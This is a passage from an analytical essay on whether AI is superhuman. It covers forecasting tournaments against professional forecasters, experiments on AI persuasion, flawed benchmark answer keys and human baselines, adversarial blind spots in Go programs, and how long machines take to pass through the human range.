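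If Yudkowsky's version is right, better general designs will keep replacing specialised components, and machines will pass quickly through the human range once they come near it. If machines in many fields stayed close to the level of ordinary practitioners for decades despite heavy investment, that would be strong evidence against a narrow human range. So would a series of general designs that each stalled at the level of the best people, unless the task left no room to do better.

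## The view that people are already near the limit, tested on forecasting and persuasion

A machine can greatly outperform the best people at a task only if they fall well short of the best possible performance. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this is true of many important tasks. They argue that chess is unusual because people are so limited at it that machines can play far better. In many other areas, they think, chance affects the outcome so much that even an ideal performer would often be wrong, and people already do almost as well as that performer would.

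They named two tasks on which events could prove them wrong. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Scott Alexander, who quotes the passage on his blog Astral Codex Ten, generally disagrees with them but wrote in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this argument.

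### Irreducible error in a forecast

A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it the probability f. The squared error is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so the expected error is

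p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the avoidable error. For an event with a true probability of 20%, they add up as follows.

| Forecast | Irreducible error | Avoidable error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

A perfect forecaster scores 0.16, and someone who always says 30% scores 0.17. A machine that removed all of that person's avoidable error would improve the score by only about 6%.

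People can be far from the limit even when irreducible error is high. An evenly balanced election has the largest possible irreducible error, 0.25, but a pundit who gives one side a 90% chance has an expected error of 0.41. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to claim that trained people have little avoidable error left.

Ordinary forecasters clearly have room to improve. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, found that much of the improvement came from reducing noise, or random variation in judgment, whether the organisers trained forecasters, put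 them in teams or picked out the most talented. A program can easily reduce its noise by averaging several runs, so machines may be able to outperform even the best people if those people's forecasts still contain noise.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the challenger seems to have a 20% chance in each of 100 elections, the average irreducible error is 0.16. If better local information then divides them into 50 where the chance is 5% and 50 where it is 35%, the error falls to about 0.14, although the elections themselves have not changed. A machine may therefore lower the limit as well as approach it, because it can read far more than any person. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger when no amount of reading would help, for instance when the result depends on an accident that has not happened yet.

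Nobody can observe the true probability of a single election's outcome, so we can't calculate how close human forecasters are to the limit of accuracy. The most convincing evidence that they are not close would be a forecaster that reliably beats them by a wide margin.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run the most direct test of the prediction about forecasting. In five tournaments, it compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters ("Pros") on questions both had answered. It hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. On its scale, zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the Pros did better. The first three results below are from *AI forecasting in 2026*, and the last two from Metaculus.

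| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In the first four tournaments, the bots did not clearly gain on the Pros. They then closed nearly all of the gap in less than a year. The 2026 comparison used ten Pros and 99 questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to elections. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

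Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between the two teams, but it warns that this does not mean they tied. The interval includes both a small lead for the bots and a lead of almost five points for the Pros, about a quarter of the Pros' lead in mid-2025. The bots did best on questions with numerical answers, scoring 3.47, and worse on yes-or-no questions, scoring −2.51. Many geopolitical questions are yes-or-no, though Metaculus cautions that the samples behind these scores are small.

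The individual results favour people more clearly. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The leading Pro averaged 25.3 points per question in this ranking, and the leading bot averaged 20.5. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because when so many individuals compete, luck will rank some of them too high or too low. Luck could also have raised all the Pros' scores together if their forecasts were similar and the questions happened to suit them.

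These results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not meaningfully outperform trained people, since a machine can match people without outperforming them. But the results would look the same if the bots were passing through the human level on the way to a much higher one.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open, seasonal forecasting contest with about 50 questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. During the summer contest, Metaculus forecasters estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win. On 5 September a bot won, and other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million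 between them.

A contest of this length cannot reliably identify the best forecaster. Suppose one entrant gives the true probability of 20% on 50 independent questions and another always says 30%. The second entrant gets the better score if at least 13 of the 50 events happen, which occurs about 19% of the time. The number of questions needed before the expected gap is twice its standard error is

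n = 16p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

For this pair it is 256, or 1,024 if the weaker entrant says 25% instead. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely both good and lucky. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with a provisional summer ranking, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten had repeated their success.

The scoring rules may also have helped the bots, because entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest. This rewards prompt updating, and a bot can check the news on every question without getting tired. That is a real advantage, but it is different from judging the same facts better.

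Strong forecasters may also not have entered these tournaments, so the machines did not necessarily face the best opposition. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, describes tournament successes like these as closer to "exhibition results" than to stringent head-to-head contests. Its author wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

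The Cup is good evidence that bots are among the strong forecasters on questions that resolve within four months. But it does not show the large, repeatable lead that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, is a larger test. Half its questions are about data series, such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often require judgment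 about one-off events.

The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures do not prove equal accuracy, because a test with too little data can also miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for the AI systems.

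The human forecasts are the weakest part of the comparison. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute must adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts did not change, because the reference point for the scale moved.

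Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated very little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor singled out teams in their prediction. A machine that equals the median of people who worked separately has not yet been tested against such teams.

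Early results have also misled people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. That list covers only data questions. On market questions in April, the best AI system's error was still about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. The July ranking can also change, though it may last longer because it uses resolved questions of both kinds.

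### The market price as an opponent

For each market question, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A forecaster can therefore get a good score by copying that price. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's price on the due date. As of 11 August, 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests.

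The correction matters because an interval with a 2.5% chance of missing the truth in one direction will do so about twice in 90 tries. Ninety of the forecasters could plausibly have matched or beaten the market, and two of them, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, appeared to beat it, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. Dominus still takes both seriously because others had named them as the leading candidates before this analysis. On that reading, there is some evidence that each has a small edge, but it isn't firmly established for either.

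Most of the ordinary models depended heavily on the price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Simply copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. But the superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one of them explicitly used a price as a starting point.

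The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions with the market's, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The system only matched the market, and by its own explanations it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example, a single correct call in September 2025, is almost no evidence of greater skill, because superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s.

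A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which suggests that some prices contained large avoidable errors. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect nobody to clearly beat the market if prices were already close to the true probabilities. Astral Codex Ten offers an explanation that does not require superhuman judgment. A bot can examine hundreds of small markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse a single mispriced one. The developer told Alexander that he could not do it again, because his bot had already taken most of the easy money. The case may also be unrepresentative, since successful gamblers are more likely than unsuccessful ones to tell their stories.

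### How much room is left above the best forecasters

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting. He and several co-authors compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only slightly better. In the newsletter's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he concludes that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting.

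Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. In the football data, the prediction markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than the score for saying 50% every time. On Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, the Pros' score was 0.13 better than that baseline. People have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from the Metaculus questions as the sports results suggest is possible.

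Saying 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25, so the 0.13 figure implies that the Pros score about 0.12. That score is the sum of their irreducible and avoidable error, so it roughly bounds each. If chance accounts for 0.11 of it, a machine can barely improve on them, but if chance accounts for 0.06, a machine could halve their score. It isn't possible to tell from the existing data which case is correct.

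Alexander uses analogies to estimate how much room for improvement is left. He supposes that machines might eventually exceed the best people by as much as earlier improvements exceeded what came before. On a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, his three analogies give limits of 56, 65 and 85. For an event that will happen but that a market puts at 50%, forecasters at those levels would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that the arithmetic is very rough and relies partly on AI, so the figures are best treated as an illustration of how a real lead in forecasting could still look modest.

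He puts the chance that machines will go well beyond the best people at about 70%. Reeves expects that they won't, but thinks this result would prove little. He regards forecasting as one of the exceptional tasks with high irreducible error, and mathematics and programming as more typical of what AI will do. He compares people tying with AI at forecasting to a tie at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. This is a fair objection to testing the whole argument on forecasting. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, they would need separate evidence that people are near the limit in medicine, law or management.

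### Four experiments on persuasion

The formula for squared error does not apply to persuasion, because a persuader is not estimating a true probability. The equivalent claim is that there is a limit to how much listeners will change their minds, and that skilled people already come close to it. Recent experiments contradict this claim for opinions on public policy, at least in written conversations.

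Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They registered each design before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

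The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Another group were the top performers from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public had competed to persuade strangers. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

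| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions about 50% more than the elite debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate analysis of each experiment on its own, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

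Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. This comes close to superhuman performance, in the strict sense, at changing strangers' opinions by text. It does not show that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general, because the experiments included no politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and no friends or doctors whom the listener already trusted.

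### Where the advantage came from

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With those limits, the AI lost its lead and had the same estimated effect as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points for the difference.

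The researchers think that the number of factual claims explains much of the advantage. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of people and machines, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but a correlation among so few groups does not prove that the claims caused the effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number did, which suggests that claims do not have to be true to persuade.

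The tie suggests that the AI does not choose its arguments better than a champion debater, which defenders of the human limit could take as support. But slow writing is itself a human limitation, and a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. Speed also contributes to a chess engine's strength, and nobody considers its victories invalid for that reason. The AI's speed explains its lead in text but does not remove it, though the lead might shrink in spoken conversation, where a machine cannot deliver 300 words in a second.

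The experiments may also have slowed people down. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a library of prepared answers could send far more information. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned teams and simple automated tools, but these experiments tested neither against the AI.

### Donations and self-interest

The fourth experiment measured an action by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The researchers compared the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

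This is a large lead over people with relevant experience, and it shows that the advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers. It still does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Someone who gives a few pence to help children may be doing something they value, and loses almost nothing. Changing one's opinion on a policy is even further from acting against one's own interest. A test of the prediction would involve persuading people to do something they have much stronger reasons to resist, such as accepting a bad contract or handing their savings to a fraudster.

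The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Changing people's behaviour for longer would probably require repeated conversations.

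A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's site, argues that people who notice someone working against their goals analyse the attempt and adapt to it, which makes them harder to persuade. This depends on their noticing, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. That is some reason to worry about a machine that misleads people about their own interests, but it is only indirect evidence against the prediction.

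The persuasion result is therefore strong evidence against the broader idea that skilled people are near the limit, but the narrower prediction about self-interest remains untested. The prediction about forecasting has been tested fairly directly, but those tests have not found a clear lead for machines.

### What would settle the question

The best test for forecasting would be a new contest between current AI systems and teams of superforecasters who can discuss the questions, use simple tools and update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another single round would also go out of date, and proposes a continuing public contest with questions from real decision-makers and several time horizons. It says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*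 that the leading AI companies have not responded to its open invitation. It also insists that Metaculus Pros, though good, are not the same as its own certified superforecasters.

Such a contest would need several hundred geopolitical questions, and more if many of them depended on the same war or election. The organisers should decide in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful, since the prediction doesn't specify one. They should also include some questions without a market price. If AI teams won by that margin in two or three successive seasons, the forecasting half of the prediction would be wrong. If they improved for years at mathematics and programming but stayed level with the best human teams at forecasting, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander expects the results to point fairly clearly in one direction within a year and to be decisive within two.

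Short-term questions would still leave much of forecasting untested. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers there are now using a computer strategy game to study causal forecasts, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Forecasts over decades are harder to check, and AI systems may be better or worse at them than their four-month results suggest.

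Researchers could test persuasion by having AI systems and skilled people argue for a choice that plainly pays the participant less than the alternative. The sums would have to be large enough to matter to participants, and the researchers could restore any losses afterwards. The human side should include teams with prepared material, and some conversations should take place by voice. A large AI lead under those conditions would contradict the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it. If participants stopped following the advice of either the AI systems or the people once real money was at stake, the AI's lead on policy opinions would be weak evidence that it can persuade people to act against their own interests.

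## When a claim of superhuman performance holds up

Many of the arguments over forecasting and persuasion were about whether AI and people had been compared fairly. ForecastBench, for instance, still measures new AI systems against forecasts that people made in 2024. Claims about other tasks have similar faults, most of which make the AI look better than it is.

### Underpaid readers and partial tests

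*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that machines had overtaken people at understanding language, concentrating on two benchmarks. SuperGLUE has ten tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages. By the published scores, the best systems beat people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and on the two versions of SQuAD by 8.3 and 4.1 points. ChatGPT, then new, scored below both these specialised systems and the human baselines.

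Most of the people in these comparisons were crowd workers, who do small jobs online. On one SuperGLUE task they earned $3.60 an hour on average. For the first version of SQuAD, the organisers paid $9 an hour and advised workers to answer five questions every two minutes. Crowd workers answering at that pace are much weaker opponents for an AI system than Kasparov was for Deep Blue.

Conditions also differed. The machines answered every question in the SuperGLUE tests, while on most tasks people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test, and scored 89%. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. If people score p on n randomly chosen questions, the standard error of their score is

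√(p(1 − p)/n)

For BoolQ, the standard error of the human score is about 3 percentage points, so people's score on the full test could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The machine's lead may only reflect which 100 questions the people received.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but that they could not claim the opposite either, because nobody had run the comparison under fair conditions. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the conclusion about the systems is out of date, but comparisons with a weak human baseline are still unreliable, however strong the model.

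Later work suggests that the problem is widespread. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines for general-purpose models. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and machines reliably, and they offered a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why.

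### Faulty answer keys

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports rates of invalid questions that reach 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The rates come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), for which reviewers checked only the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, so they don't apply to each benchmark as a whole.

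The figures also appear to be counts that the AI Index has labelled as percentages. Each of the 50 questions is worth 2%, so every percentage should be even, yet the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues report a maximum of 84%, which is exactly 42 out of 50. If the figures are counts, they imply the following minimum rates.

| Benchmark | Invalid, out of 50 checked | Questions in the benchmark | Minimum share invalid |
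|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42 | 997 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31 | 565 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 26 | 560 | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 23 | 998 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 9 | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 6 | 252 | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 6 | 261 | 2.3% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 2 | 271 | 0.7% |
| OpenbookQA | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |

The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the remaining questions this way. The rates also depend on what counts as invalid. Truong and colleagues classify 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (about 9%) as invalid, using labels from an earlier audit that looked for ambiguous questions and wrong answers. When they also counted grading faults, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because of the automatic grader. On a question about the price of ice creams, for example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

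They looked for questions that broke the usual pattern, in which models that do better on the whole test also do better on each question. If weak models pass a question and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. In one Thai exam question, a scanning error had changed a numeral seven into a three, so none of the options was correct.

Such errors can also change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared before the earlier audit corrected GSM8K, and second afterwards.

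Faulty answer keys can also favour machines over people. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a person who gets everything right scores 95%. A machine can score higher if it has learned patterns in the training data that happen to predict the wrong answers. Tedeschi and colleagues found a SuperGLUE question about whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. It is fine according to the passage, but bad according to the key. In another key, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" is marked wrong, though they mean the same thing, so careful reading doesn't help with either question.

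### Familiar questions and misleading averages

A model's training data may already contain the test questions, or very similar ones. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a study in which BART, an early language model, answered questions from the WebQuestions set from memory. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Outsiders often cannot check newer models for this overlap. According to Stanford HAI, critics suggested in 2025 that Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, which Meta disputed.

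New questions can still contain shortcuts. In some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. The crowd workers who wrote the tests had often used words such as "not" when they needed a contradiction, so models could get many of the answers from the second sentence alone.

A machine with a high average score can also fail on nearly every case of a particular kind. Some language models translated ordinary sentences into a formal notation very accurately, but got almost none right when the sentences had a more complex structure than those in training. Performance can vary just as sharply between tasks. A Google model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only about half the time, compared with about 90% for people.

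### When people's labels are the answer key

Some tasks have no list of correct answers, so researchers ask several people to label each item, for example as a positive or negative film review, and treat the majority label as correct. A machine that is always right will lose points wherever the majority is wrong. This matters in practice because machines can become better than the people they learn from. Research dating back to 1970 found that even a simple model trained to imitate experts could outperform them, perhaps because it did not copy their random lapses.

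Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to compare the two without knowing the correct answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average person could have and the lowest accuracy the machine could have:

average person's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between people)

machine's accuracy ≥ its agreement with the majority label

If two people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items, so they agree on at least 81%. If two equally accurate people agree on only 81% of items, each can be right at most 90% of the time, which is the square root of their agreement rate, provided that one being right does not make the other more likely to be wrong.

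Suppose five people label a large set of photographs, any two of them agree 81% of the time, and a machine agrees with the majority 93% of the time. The exact formula, which counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, shows that the average person is at most 92.1% accurate. The machine is at least 93% accurate, so it leads by at least 0.9 points. Leaving out self-agreement gives a limit of about 90% and a lead of 3 points, but this is only an approximation with so few people.

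Xu and colleagues applied the method to three real tasks.

| Task | Average person, at most | Best model listed, at least | Reported confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| Positive or negative opinion (SST-2) | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Opinion on a five-step scale (SST-5) | 79.0% | 59.1% | no lead shown |

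The 99.99% confidence is too high because it uses the approximate limit for people, 87.9%. With the exact limit, the same formula gives roughly 70%.

The machine's minimum also depends on the assumption that, when the majority label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat that mistake. A machine trained on people's labels may well have learned the same mistakes. The assumption held in two artificial tasks, where people and machines named the most common colour or shape in a picture. Xu and colleagues advise others to test it on a small set of items with known answers.

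Even where the method works, it compares the machine with the average labeller. It cannot show that a machine is superhuman in the strict sense, because the best labeller may be far more accurate than average.

### The blind spot in Go programs

Go has none of these grading problems, but strong Go programs have a blind spot that even amateurs have exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found it in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. An adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

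The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained a second adversary, which exposed a more serious weakness. KataGo often failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It still won 72% of games against the original version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

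Even amateurs could beat the adversaries that beat KataGo. A single Elo rating for each player cannot describe these results, because if KataGo is rated above champions, an adversary that loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against it. The weakness was not limited to one program. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

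KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped only in part. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After more of this training, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. The extra training seems to have made the weakness harder to exploit, but the adversaries could still find it.

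### Average strength or worst-case strength

One could argue that KataGo was never superhuman, since a champion would not lose repeatedly to such a weak player. A person would probably notice the trick after a game or two, whereas a fixed program will lose to it every time. But KataGo faced a harsher test than any human champion has, because nobody can copy a champion and practise against the copy until a weakness appears. We therefore do not know how many blind spots champions have.

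It therefore makes sense to call KataGo superhuman at ordinary play and to report the weakness separately. Burden argues that the purpose of an evaluation is to predict how a system will perform in use, and an average predicts this only if the cases in use resemble those in the test. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 28% against those who know how to exploit the weakness. If one opponent in 100 knows how, KataGo wins about 99% of its games, but if half do, it wins only 64%.

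Average accuracy may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because nobody is trying to make it fail. Worst-case performance matters much more for a program that detects fraud, since criminals will look for its weaknesses and share them. It also matters when a single failure can do serious harm, as in driving.

### What a sound claim needs

A claim that a machine is superhuman at a task is sound if it meets these conditions:

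1. The comparison group includes the best people available, with enough preparation and pay to do their best.
2. People and machines answer the same questions. Any difference in time, tools or number of attempts has a stated reason, which matters in medicine, where some trials have barred doctors from looking things up.
3. The questions are new, or the organisers have kept them out of the training data.
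4. Experts have checked the answer key, especially where strong performers disagree with it.
5. The test is large enough to rule out luck. If people and a machine each answer a separate random sample and score around 90%, a lead of 3 points is twice its standard error only when each sample has about 800 questions.
6. The results include scores for different kinds of question, and someone has deliberately searched for weaknesses.
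7. The organisers publish each person's answers. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend this because it lets others calculate the best person's score as well as the average.

Few results meet every condition. OpenAI's win in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final does well on the first four but falls short on the fifth because the final had only five problems. The 2015 ImageNet result fails the first because its human baseline came from one person.

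### People working with AI as the comparison

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that even a fair contest between people and machines measures the wrong thing. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and a benchmark that rewards beating people encourages developers to build systems that replace people. They would rather measure how much better people do with an AI system than without it. This would give developers a reason to improve abilities that most benchmarks don't test, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty.

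A system's score alone is also a poor guide to how much the system will help people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which choosing the most accurate AI could make the team of people and AI less effective, because people found it harder to tell when the AI would be wrong. In a study of creative work, feedback from a language model helped non-experts come closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft.

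Team tests are slower and more expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. Someone very experienced with AI tools may get much more out of the same system than a beginner. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use ordinary benchmarks for quick screening and save trials with real participants for systems close to release. They suggest starting with software, using real problems from open-source projects. Some programmers would work alone and others with an AI system, either side by side or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the problems by itself.

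Their argument is a good reason to add team tests, but a team's score cannot show whether the machine alone is superhuman. The proposed trial could help assess both the team and the machine alone because it includes people alone and AI alone. It could also show whether people still contribute much to the team, which they no longer seem to do in chess.

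## How long machines take to pass through the human range

Even a sound comparison shows only how well a machine performs against people when it is tested. Whether progress within a domain is gradual also depends on the crossing time, which is how long machines take to go from a low to a high level of human performance. Researchers at AI Impacts have worked out crossing times for several tasks. For each task, they chose the two levels, looked for the first machine to reach each one, and subtracted the dates.

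| Task | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the best player | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | about 49 |
| Go | by 1987, better than a beginner | 2017, level with the best player | more than 30 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert | 2016, level with experts | about 20 |
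| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

### Where the dates come from

Chess rates people and machines on the same scale, but even there the evidence for when machines entered the human range is weak. A graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957, but AI Impacts could not find his sources. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing seven years longer. The length also depends on which event marks the end. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) counted about four decades because she stopped at Kasparov's defeat instead of Rybka's higher rating.

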